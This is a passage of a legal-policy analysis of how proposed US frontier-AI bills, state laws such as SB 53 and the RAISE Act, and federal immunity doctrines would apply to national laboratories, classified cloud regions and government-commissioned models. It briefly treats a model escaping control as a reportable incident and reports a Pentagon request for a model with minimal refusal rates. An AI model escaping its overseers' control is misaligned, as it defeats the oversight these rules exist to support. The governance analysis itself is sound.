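Both detailed bills also require a link to interstate or foreign commerce. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers systems "for use in" such commerce, and the FRONTIER Act covers models made available or used in it. Courts usually read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", the phrase Congress uses when it wants the widest reach. A model that Argonne published for scientists around the world would almost certainly meet the requirement, but one that Triad trained for weapons designers and kept inside Los Alamos might not. In that case, neither bill would cover the model, even though Triad is a private company.

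Many cases would fall in between. Los Alamos is in New Mexico and Livermore is in California, so a model that the two weapons laboratories shared would cross state lines. Lawyers could dispute whether a free transfer between two government-owned sites counts as commerce.

The FRONTIER Act then divides developers by size, and its heaviest duties depend on revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had gross revenues above $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

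These revenue and spending tests make little sense for an agency, which is funded by appropriations. Triad would probably pass the revenue test for a large developer, because its contract is worth billions, but it would struggle to reach $1 billion in AI spending unless the price of a new supercomputer counted. If it fell short, it would avoid the duties to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. It would still have to publish a report when it gave a new frontier model to an outside user, and to tell Commerce within 72 hours if it learned that someone had stolen the model's weights or that the model had escaped control.

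### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

The only express protection for government activity in the two detailed bills is in the July FRONTIER text's definition of "catastrophic risk", which excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The term otherwise means a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon.

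The drafters may only have wanted to spare companies from having to treat military customers as a hazard. If the Air Force uses a company's model to plan a lawful strike that kills 60 people, the company should not have to list the strike as a catastrophe in its safety report. On this reading, the exclusion covers the government's use of a finished model and does not affect training.

A laboratory could read the exclusion more broadly. It could argue that the training is itself lawful federal activity, because Triad trains the model under a federal contract, on a federal machine, for a purpose that Congress has funded. Any danger from the training would then fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and the commerce secretary could not issue an emergency order over it, because that power depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk".

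The broad reading is awkward when the government lawfully starts a training run and the resulting model escapes its control. Triad would argue that the risk came from the run, while Commerce would argue that it came from the escape, which nobody had authorised. Commerce seems to have the better argument, because an exclusion for lawful activity should not cover an accident simply because a lawful programme preceded it. Even if Triad won, it would still have to report the escape, because the bill lists loss of control as an incident in its own right.

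### Inspectors at a weapons laboratory

A regulator with authority over a laboratory still needs access to it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally. At Los Alamos, such an evaluator might need to see nuclear weapons data, and the Energy Department decides who receives the clearance for that. The department would therefore have some control over its own inspectors, and could delay a hostile inspector's clearance for months without denying it.

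The FRONTIER Act relies more on written reports. Developers can remove national security information from the reports they publish, but they must send Commerce the complete version. If they supply a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, they can postpone publication as long as Commerce gets its copy on time. This arrangement would suit a company with a Pentagon contract better than a nuclear laboratory, because the bill requires Commerce to limit access to incident reports to staff who need to know but sets up no special channel for classified ones.

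The drafters do not appear to have had weapons laboratories in mind. When Commerce issues an emergency order, it must notify the congressional committees on commerce, energy and the judiciary, and it can add a classified annex. It does not have to notify the armed services or intelligence committees. The House likewise referred the bill to its committees on energy and commerce and on science.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has fewer of these problems because the energy secretary would run the tests, so Los Alamos would not have to send secrets to another department. The bill provides for classified testing from the start, and the secretary could demand a model's code, training data and weights. The tests would be less independent, however, because the secretary would be judging a model that his own department had ordered from a contractor it depends on, and the minimum fine of $1 million a day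 might come out of his own budget. The bill calls for independent outside assessments, but only "to the extent feasible".

That bill would also have the Energy Department draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". If Congress chose nationalization, the government would become the leading developer, and a law that covers only private "persons" would no longer apply to most of the developers it had covered.

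### Halting a run at Los Alamos

Suppose Triad starts a run of 2×10²⁶ operations for the Energy Department, and the commerce secretary comes to believe the model will soon escape control. Under the July FRONTIER text, the secretary could provisionally order Triad to stop, with advance notice unless there was no time for it. Triad would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it repeatedly on fresh findings. Triad could challenge the final order only in the federal court in Washington, D.C.

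The order would bind Triad, its affiliates, its successors and any other "person" who knowingly helped to break it. The presumption applies to that word as well, so the Energy Department could claim that the order did not bind it and send civil servants to continue the run. Those civil servants might want independent legal advice before agreeing.

The Energy Department could stop the run more simply, because its contract with Triad lets it halt work by written order. But the FRONTIER Act might take this power away. Under its exclusivity clause, the federal government may restrict a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the commerce secretary. Read literally, the clause would bar the energy secretary from citing that risk to stop a run at the department's own laboratory. It would also let Triad sue, though a contractor is unlikely to sue its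 main customer over this, and the department could cite cost or scheduling instead. The clause would not apply if the broad reading of the federal activity exclusion were correct, because the run would then pose no catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

More likely, the Commerce Department would want to stop the training run and the Energy Department would want to continue it. The attorney general enforces emergency orders under the bill but also represents the Energy Department in court. A 1979 executive order requires departments whose heads serve at the president's pleasure to submit legal disputes with each other to the attorney general before going to court, unless a statute assigns the decision to someone else. In practice, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would write an opinion on whether the bill covers the laboratory, and the two secretaries would follow it or appeal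 to the president.

State attorneys general, who do not answer to the president, would have a limited role under the July text. Those who opt in could sue a developer for failing to file its reports, but they could not enforce an emergency order. The federal attorney general could also suspend a state's case by filing a federal one over the same violations. If New Mexico sued Triad for not reporting a theft of model weights, the federal attorney general could suspend that suit by filing another, then settle for a small sum.

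The new cabinet department that Sanders and Casar propose would have more staff and prestige than an office inside Commerce, but its head would still be one of several cabinet secretaries. Other bills would give more agencies authority over AI. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

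Congress can require one federal body to get a licence from another. In 1974 it gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing power over certain nuclear facilities that now belong to the Energy Department, including sites for storing high-level waste. The department needed the commission's permission to build a waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada because a statute named its facilities, and it applied in 2008. The same Congress left most of the department's weapons complex outside the commission's authority, which is some evidence that an AI bill would struggle if it tried to license Los Alamos.

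### The June 2026 framework and the demand for auditors

While Congress debates, the Trump administration already influences which models companies release. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Under the order, according to Conner, the government seeks access to models up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into a formal licence.

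The reviews give agencies an early look at companies' models, and nothing known about them extends that scrutiny to models the agencies build themselves. They take place before release, so a model that a laboratory keeps for its own researchers might never undergo one. The unpublished framework could still cover government models, since the president needs no statute to direct the energy secretary to submit a model for review.

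The administration has also used compulsion. Conner reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls govern the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners, so they gave Commerce power over a company with customers around the world. They give it much less power over a training run at Los Alamos, because training a model inside the country is not an export and the export rules include a licence exception for many shipments by federal agencies.

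The bills could still affect the laboratories through export controls. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even within the United States. Berkeley and Argonne employ many foreign scientists, so a rule that treated a model's weights as controlled technology could limit who worked on the project. It could also stop a laboratory from publishing the weights, and either restriction would apply regardless of how many operations the training run used.

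In the newest measure, Hashim and colleagues report, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. They mention no penalty for missing the deadline. The auditors may also lack settled methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an OpenAI proposal for federal rules, pointed out that third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist.

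The demand almost certainly does not apply to the national laboratories today, because none is known to have trained a frontier model. It could become relevant if Argonne carries out its plan to train frontier models on Equinox and Solstice. The White House would then have to decide whether "frontier developers" includes a company that runs a laboratory for the government, and the Energy Department would have to decide whether to let that company's auditors in.

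## Classified cloud regions and models commissioned by governments

American military and intelligence agencies rent computers from private companies and use models that private companies trained. A cap on private developers would therefore limit what these agencies could buy. The cap would be harder to apply when a company adapts a model for a secret customer, or when an agency rents chips and does its own training, because the people who know about the work may not be allowed to tell a regulator.

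### How a classified region works

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses its own servers in its classified regions and keeps those regions physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. Government officials must accredit a region before agencies can put secret data in it. AWS designed its Secret region to meet a Defense Department security guide that sorts systems into impact levels. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers secret data. Level 7, a semi-official term according to Breaking Defense (2026), refers to more sensitive networks.

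Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its first region for top-secret work in 2014 and its first for secret work in 2017, and has since added a second of each. AWS normally owns and runs the machines and agencies rent time on them, so a cluster-based rule would bind AWS whether it applied to owners or operators. Other arrangements divide the work between companies. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos agreed to put CoreWeave's AI platform inside sealed facilities for classified intelligence. Leidos will handle accreditation, security and cyber operations, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). A rule for "operators" would have to specify which of the two companies it covered.

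Few people are allowed to see what runs in a classified cloud region. They need both a security clearance and a work-related reason to know about the particular project. The company that trained a model may see nothing. When AWS began offering Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its Top Secret cloud in January 2025, it promised not to share customers' content with model providers, according to AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025). The cloud provider has to know roughly how many chips a customer uses, at least for billing, but it may not know what the customer is doing with them.

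In mid-2026 AWS also opened its Secret region to contractors' own classified work. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) calls this a first for the defence industry. MeriTalk reports that contractors get their own partition within the region. Amazon is offering up to $20 million in credits to help customers move, and federally funded research centres, which include Los Alamos, can apply. A laboratory contractor could then train a model for the Energy Department on Amazon's chips.

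### Announced capacity

Amazon made the largest announcement. In November 2025, it said it would invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for US government customers, with construction to start in 2026. The total covers the Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, which handles unclassified work, but Amazon did not say how much would go to each.

For Microsoft, Google and Oracle, the closest public figures are about money. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose all three, along with Amazon, for a cloud contract that covers every classification level and has a shared spending ceiling of $9 billion. The ceiling doesn't show how many chips the companies have installed. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including the same four, to deploy their technology on classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Letter to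 DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the Pentagon had given "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics".

Amazon's plan is large enough to matter for any threshold. If the new capacity provides as much computing per megawatt as OpenAI's campus in Abilene, it would peak at nearly 1,100 exaflops at 16-bit precision. A cluster with a tenth of that, running at 40 percent utilisation, would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 27 days. Whether Amazon will build a classified cluster of that size is unknown, because it could spread the capacity over many sites. A customer could not easily combine chips from regions that Amazon keeps apart.

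The US government does not publish the total computing power of its classified clusters, and outsiders cannot work it out from these announcements. Electricity supply gives a rough upper limit for a single site, since a company would struggle to hide a connection of several hundred megawatts. The size of the connection does not show whether the chips are training models or running them.

### Government versions of commercial models

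A "government version" may be the same model hosted elsewhere, or a model that the company has trained further. ChatGPT Gov seems to be mainly the first kind. It gives agencies access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure clouds, with extra administrative controls, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's Claude Gov, which R&D World describes as a suite of models tailored for classified work, probably involved some additional training. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal* reports that OpenAI has also offered custom national security models "on a limited basis".

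In February 2026 Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, through a partnership with the data company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and began replacing Claude. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that by 10 September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon could switch without training its own model because several companies had finished models to sell. If a cap had kept those models at an older standard, the military would have had to accept that standard or train its own model.

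Some changes that agencies want would take little compute. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a contract document the Pentagon released under the Freedom of Information Act included a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. A company can make a model refuse less often with a short round of fine-tuning, or by changing the model's instructions and filters. Either could make the model considerably more dangerous in the wrong hands without bringing it noticeably closer to a compute threshold.

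### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory runs a company's model on a government-owned machine. In January 2025 the laboratory announced a partnership to install OpenAI's o-series models, which work through problems step by step, on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI was to work with Microsoft on the deployment, and researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the system, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, where it was running o3 by late August (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

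Running a model requires a copy of its weights, so the arrangement put one of OpenAI's most closely guarded assets on a weapons laboratory's computer. Both organisations describe using the models, which involves no training compute. Anyone who controls a copy of the weights could in principle train them further, though OpenAI's terms might forbid it. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, with a combined 16-bit peak of about 2.5 exaflops. At 40 percent utilisation, it could take a little over a day to perform 10²³ operations, the point at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban further training of an existing model.

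### Training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Training on a secret document changes the model's weights, so the model may later reproduce parts of the document for someone else. A model that only answers questions about the document does not retain it once the session ends. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, accredited data centres would hold a copy of the model and the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials intended to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

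The plan would complicate outside testing as well as reporting. If users could extract secrets from the trained model, the Pentagon would probably have to treat the weights as classified, and an evaluator would need clearance just to use the model.

It is unclear whether this training has begun. In 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded prototype contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents from these deals, which The Intercept sued to obtain. All four contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. That could mean more training, or better instructions and software around the same weights. Later versions added work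 that the government redacted before releasing them.

### Who counts as the developer

The table shows how the two types of rule apply in four situations, assuming the statute covers private companies and does not mention federal agencies.

| Situation | Who trains the model | Developer-based rule | Cluster-based rule | Who could receive a full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company deploys its public model on a secret network | The company, beforehand | Covers the company's original run | Covers the original cluster, and the secret one if it is large enough | Any regulator for the training; cleared officials for the secret use |
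| A company trains a custom model under contract | The company | Covers the company | Covers the machine's private owner or operator | The contracting agency and anyone it authorises |
| An agency trains its own model on rented chips | The agency | Probably covers nobody | Covers the cloud provider | Cleared officials inside the agency and some congressional committees |
| A laboratory fine-tunes a company's weights | The laboratory's contractor | Covers the contractor if modifying a model counts | Covers the contractor if the duty falls on operators | Energy Department officials with the right clearance |

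OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon is an example of a public model being used on a classified network. OpenAI had already trained its models on commercial machines, and it can report that training to any regulator. Copying the finished weights into a classified region adds no training compute, but OpenAI might still need a release licence because the Pentagon is an outside customer.

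OpenAI also keeps a role after delivering its models. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the models run only in the cloud, that OpenAI operates the safety software around them, and that its cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI might therefore know if a model misbehaved on the secret network. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting a loss of control could then apply, but the facts of the incident might be secret. Other developers may know much less. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in a particular airstrike on Iran.

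When a company trains a custom model under a Pentagon contract, the company is also the developer, because its staff do the training with its methods. It might argue that the Pentagon "initiated" the training, a word the FRONTIER Act uses to define a developer. But a model can have two developers, so naming the Pentagon as one would not release the company from its own duties as a developer.

A $200 million contract could pay for a very large training run. If the whole sum were spent renting H100 chips at $2 an hour, it would buy 100 million chip-hours, or about 1.4×10²⁶ operations at 40 percent utilisation. The contracts also pay for engineers, briefings and exercises, so the real amount of compute is probably much smaller. A company would more likely fine-tune a model it already has. Whether the custom version is above the threshold would then depend on how the rule treats the original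 training run.

Amazon advertises chips and software that agencies can use to train models in its government regions. An agency that trained a model on these rented chips would be the developer, but a developer-based rule would probably not cover it, because courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government. The rule could cover the provider if its own staff did the work. Amazon is spending $1 billion to place AI engineers with customers, and if those engineers set up and supervised a training run, a regulator could argue that AWS had trained the model.

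A cluster-based rule works better here because AWS, a private company, owns the chips and could report a cluster's location and peak speed without knowing anything about the model. From that report, a regulator would know what the agency was able to train. A cap on individual runs would also require the job's length and purpose, information that the agency controls.

Suppose Triad, the contractor at Los Alamos, used Venado to fine-tune an OpenAI model on weapons data. Triad would be a developer under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill if it had substantially modified the model. OpenAI might never learn what the new version could do. A cluster-based rule would apply to Triad only if the rule covered operators as well as owners.

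Nuclear weapons data has its own legal category, Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act. A Commerce official who could read military secrets might therefore still lack permission to read the report's description of Triad's training set.

### How secrecy rules can stop a report

A contractor can have a duty to report and still be unable to comply. Under the executive order on classified information, a person may see such information only with a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. More importantly here, federal security rules bar contractors from passing classified information from one agency's contract to another agency unless the agency that controls the information has authorised it.

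Suppose a company finishes a custom model for an intelligence agency, and the Commerce Department's rules require a notice. If the agency refuses to permit a complete notice, the company can send an empty one or none at all. If it sends a complete one anyway, it could lose the contract and its security clearance. The employee who sent it might also face prosecution under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison for giving defence secrets to someone not entitled to receive them.

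The agency may be able to block even a report that contains no secrets. A standard Defense Department contract clause prevents companies from releasing most unclassified information about their work without approval. The Pentagon's AI prototype deals use a more flexible type of agreement outside the normal purchasing rules, so whether the agency could block a report would depend on the terms of each deal. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* points out that these agreements also do not have to appear in the government's public spending database. A regulator might therefore not know that a contract exists.

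Congress could override all of this, since a statute outranks an executive order, a regulation or a contract. But if the statute created a reporting duty without mentioning classified information, the company would have to guess whether Congress meant the duty to cover it, and most companies would follow the instructions of the agency that pays them.

Fining the company would not necessarily help, because it might need secret documents to show in its defence that the agency had forbidden the report. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft. The contractors' defence depended on military secrets, so the Court declined to decide who was at fault and left each side with the money it already had. If a court took the same approach to an AI company that had not yet paid its fine, the company would probably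 not have to pay.

### A cleared office

One fix would be for Congress to name an office whose staff may receive classified training reports. The statute would entitle those officials to the information and bar agencies from refusing permission to share it. Contractors would file over a secure network. The office could then give the ordinary regulator an unclassified summary, perhaps only the total compute and whether the run complied with the cap. The statute would also need to explicitly require agencies that train their own models to file.

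President Trump's June 2026 order on AI already created part of such a system, a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered", according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump signs executive order on advanced AI innovation and security* (2026). The order shows that the government can assess commercial models without publishing the tests. But companies take part voluntarily, and the threshold depends on cyber ability rather than training compute.

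The main weakness of a cleared office is that outsiders could not check its work. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined the testing programme. If a similar office announced that every classified run was below the cap, the public would have to trust the announcement. The NSA would also have a conflict of interest because it is part of the Defense Department, a major buyer of these models. An office in the Commerce Department would be more independent but would need other agencies to grant it access to their most restricted programmes.

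Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the office to report to the intelligence and armed services committees, which can receive classified information and do not answer to the president. An inspector general could compare an agency's filings with its cloud providers' bills to see whether it had used far more computing than it declared. That check would work on rented chips, where a private company keeps the accounts, but the records for a machine like Venado would come from the laboratory itself.

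## State AI laws and federal immunity from state regulation

California and New York have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. Both laws impose reporting duties on anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but neither caps compute. Several national laboratories are in these states, including Livermore and Berkeley in California and Brookhaven in New York. Intergovernmental immunity, the constitutional rule that a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it, would limit a state's power to apply its law to them. It is less clear how far the rule protects the companies and universities that run the laboratories.

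### The wording of SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

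California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA archive of AI laws, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same words. It also defines "person", with a list of individuals, companies and associations that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert" (bill text, New York State Senate). The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too, so the Energy Department is not a developer under the act.

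SB 53 does not define "person" or exclude government bodies. California's courts have their own presumption that general words in a state law do not cover government agencies. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state supreme court held that public school districts were not "persons" under a law against defrauding the government. The Energy Department could probably rely on the same presumption, though it would hardly need to, since immunity would protect it. Neither definition helps the private companies that run Livermore and Brookhaven.

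| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | Not mentioned | Outside the definition of "person" |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempt for academic research, if accredited and in New York |
| The state's own AI computing project | No exemption for CalCompute | Empire AI exempt |
| Conflict with a federal contract | The contract prevails | No provision |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
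| Condition for developing a model | None | Large developers file a statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| Highest penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both laws put their heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model. A laboratory contractor with a budget above that figure would probably count as large, although it could argue that government reimbursements are not revenue. Smaller developers have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a model when they release it.

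A laboratory that used its model only internally would not have to file the release report, because to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. It would still have to send summaries about internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. For Livermore, those summaries could cover a model used to design nuclear weapons.

Both laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this exemption among several that legislators added to SB 53 by amendment. The federal FRONTIER Act uses almost the same phrase and, as in the state laws, it is unclear whether the phrase covers training a model or only using one.

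SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. The Energy Department could therefore exempt Livermore from a particular duty by writing a contrary instruction into the laboratory's contract. Without such an instruction, the contract may help California, because the department's standard terms require laboratory contractors to comply with applicable state laws, though the two sides would then dispute whether SB 53 is "applicable".

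SB 53's whistleblower protection might be in strict conflict with the secrecy agreements that Livermore's cleared employees sign. The law forbids a developer to sign a contract that stops its safety staff from telling the state attorney general about a catastrophic danger. The secrecy agreements would prevail for classified facts, but an employee could still report an unclassified problem. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

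California's SB 53 gives the national laboratories a possible seat on the consortium that is to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, once the legislature funds it. But the law does not exempt the laboratories from the duties of a developer.

### From a bank tax to liquor reports

Intergovernmental immunity originated in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court held that states may not tax or otherwise burden the federal government's lawful operations. Maryland had taxed the notes of a bank chartered by Congress, and James McCulloch, the cashier of its Baltimore branch, refused to pay. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that the power to tax the bank included the power to destroy it, and that Maryland's voters would be taxing an institution that belonged to the people of every state.

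A century later, Maryland fined a Post Office driver for driving a mail truck without a state licence. The Court overturned the conviction in *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), because the state could not keep him from doing his job until he met qualifications beyond those the federal government had judged sufficient. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought federal employees still had to obey some state laws, and suggested that a general rule about how to turn at street corners might bind a mail driver.

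Courts once extended the immunity to many businesses that dealt with the government, but began cutting it back in the late 1930s. The modern test comes from *North Dakota v. United States* (1990). Military bases in North Dakota bought liquor directly from suppliers in other states, and the state worried that untaxed bottles would end up in local shops. It required the suppliers to label bottles bound for the bases and to file monthly reports on their shipments. Some suppliers stopped selling to the bases, and another raised its prices.

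The Court upheld both rules. Four justices said that a state law is invalid only if it regulates the United States directly, or discriminates against the federal government or those it deals with. The suppliers had to do the labelling and reporting, and the state's liquor rules as a whole did not treat the military worse than other buyers. The extra cost to the government did not make the rules unlawful. The justices divided five to four over the labels but agreed unanimously on the reports, which suggests that a state law requiring only information may be easier to defend.

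### When a contractor shares the immunity

A laboratory contractor operates federal property and does federal work, so it is much closer to the government than an independent liquor supplier that sells to the military. The Supreme Court has treated such contractors as separate from the government for some purposes but not others.

Courts separate laboratory contractors from the federal government most clearly in tax cases. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court let the state tax the receipts and purchases of three companies that managed or served the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories. The government ultimately bore the cost, but the Court declined to treat the companies as part of the Energy Department because they had their own employees and pursued their own profits.

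*Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988) supports federal immunity from state regulation, although the state-law claim in the case succeeded. The Court began from the principle that a federally owned facility doing a federal job is shielded from direct state regulation, even if a private contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly authorizes that regulation. Goodyear Atomic ran an Ohio uranium plant owned by the Energy Department. Esto Miller, a mechanic there, broke his ankle in a fall and claimed the extra workers' compensation that Ohio awarded when an employer had broken a state safety rule. He won because a federal statute lets states apply their compensation laws on federal property as they would on private property.

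The two decisions are compatible if a tax on the company is legally different from an order about how to run the plant. An earlier case, *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), shows how this distinction applies to licences. Arkansas fined a construction company for starting work on an Air Force base without a state contractor's licence. The Air Force had already judged the company fit for the job, so the Court ruled that the state could not demand a second approval.

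In *United States v. Washington* (2022), a unanimous Court struck down a state law that discriminated against federal contractors. Hanford, in Washington State, once made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and contractors now clean it up for the Energy Department. In 2018 the state made it easier for their workers to claim compensation, by presuming that illnesses such as certain cancers came from the job. The law covered only people who worked at Hanford for federal contractors, so it raised those contractors' costs and nobody else's. The Court held that the statute that had helped Miller lets states apply general compensation laws to federal work, but does not let them single that work out. By the time of the ruling, the state had replaced the law with one that did not mention federal contractors.

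A state law can be unconstitutional even when it applies equally to private and federal business. California banned privately run detention centres, including those GEO Group ran for ICE, the federal immigration agency. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held by eight votes to three that the ban was probably unconstitutional as applied to ICE, because it would have overridden the agency's decision to rely on private centres in California and forced it to change its whole operation there. The dissenting judges thought the ban satisfied the North Dakota test, because it bound only private companies and treated ICE's contractors no worse than anyone else's.

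### The advantage of a general law

A state law aimed at "AI training at national laboratories" would fail under the Hanford decision almost regardless of what it required. The reasoning behind the rule against discrimination goes back to Marshall's worry about Maryland's voters. A law that burdens only federal work affects nobody with much influence in the state capital. If the law also binds Google and OpenAI, they will complain about excessive costs, and the laboratories will benefit from their lobbying.

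To count as general, a state law must treat federal contractors as well as it treats those who deal with the state itself; treating them like private companies is not enough. In *Phillips Chemical v. Dumas Independent School District* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas tax that fell more heavily on a company leasing federal land than on companies leasing state land. New York's RAISE Act could fail this test because it exempts the state-backed Empire AI consortium and New York universities doing academic research, but not a federal laboratory doing similar science. New York could reply that a laboratory contractor is more like a technology company than a university. If a court disagreed, the state could fix the law by extending the exemption to Brookhaven or removing it for everyone. California's SB 53 does not have this problem because it exempts neither CalCompute nor the state's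 universities.

### Livermore

Suppose Lawrence Livermore National Security, the company that runs Livermore, trained a general-purpose model for the NNSA with 2×10²⁶ operations. The run would use all of El Capitan for about four months. The company is a "person" under any ordinary reading of SB 53, and its staff would have done the training.

A California cap at 10²⁶ operations would very probably fail, because the state would be deciding which models the weapons programme may have. That is more intrusive than telling ICE where it may hold detainees. The state could argue that the NNSA remained free to train the model with civil servants or in another state. But ICE could likewise have built and staffed its own centres, and the Ninth Circuit still ruled for GEO. In *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014), the same court had rejected a special California law on cleaning up radioactive contamination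 at a former nuclear research site near Los Angeles. It held that the law directly regulated the Energy Department, which was responsible for the clean-up, even though contractors did the work.

A California licence requirement would fail for the same reason as the Arkansas one, since the NNSA has already chosen the contractor and approved the project. It would fail even if California granted every application, because the state would still be claiming the right to refuse.

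A reporting duty has a better chance. California would compare the company to the liquor suppliers, which had to report on their dealings with the military. The company would answer that its employees operate a federal machine for a federal purpose, as Goodyear Atomic's did, while the liquor suppliers did not run the bases. For weapons work, the company has the stronger case, and most of what California would want to know would be classified. California's position improves if it asks only for unclassified facts, such as whether an incident has injured someone outside the laboratory.

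SB 53 also requires a large developer to write a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer does not. This looks more like regulation of how Livermore does its work than a duty to report information does, so a court might enforce the incident-reporting requirement but not the framework requirement.

SB 53 also offers a way to avoid the dispute. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's requirements, and a developer can then follow that instead. The federal document does not have to require reports to California, so if the Energy Department wrote such a rule for its laboratories and the office designated it, Livermore's reports would stay inside the federal government. New York allows the same arrangement but requires the developer to send the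 state a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal officials.

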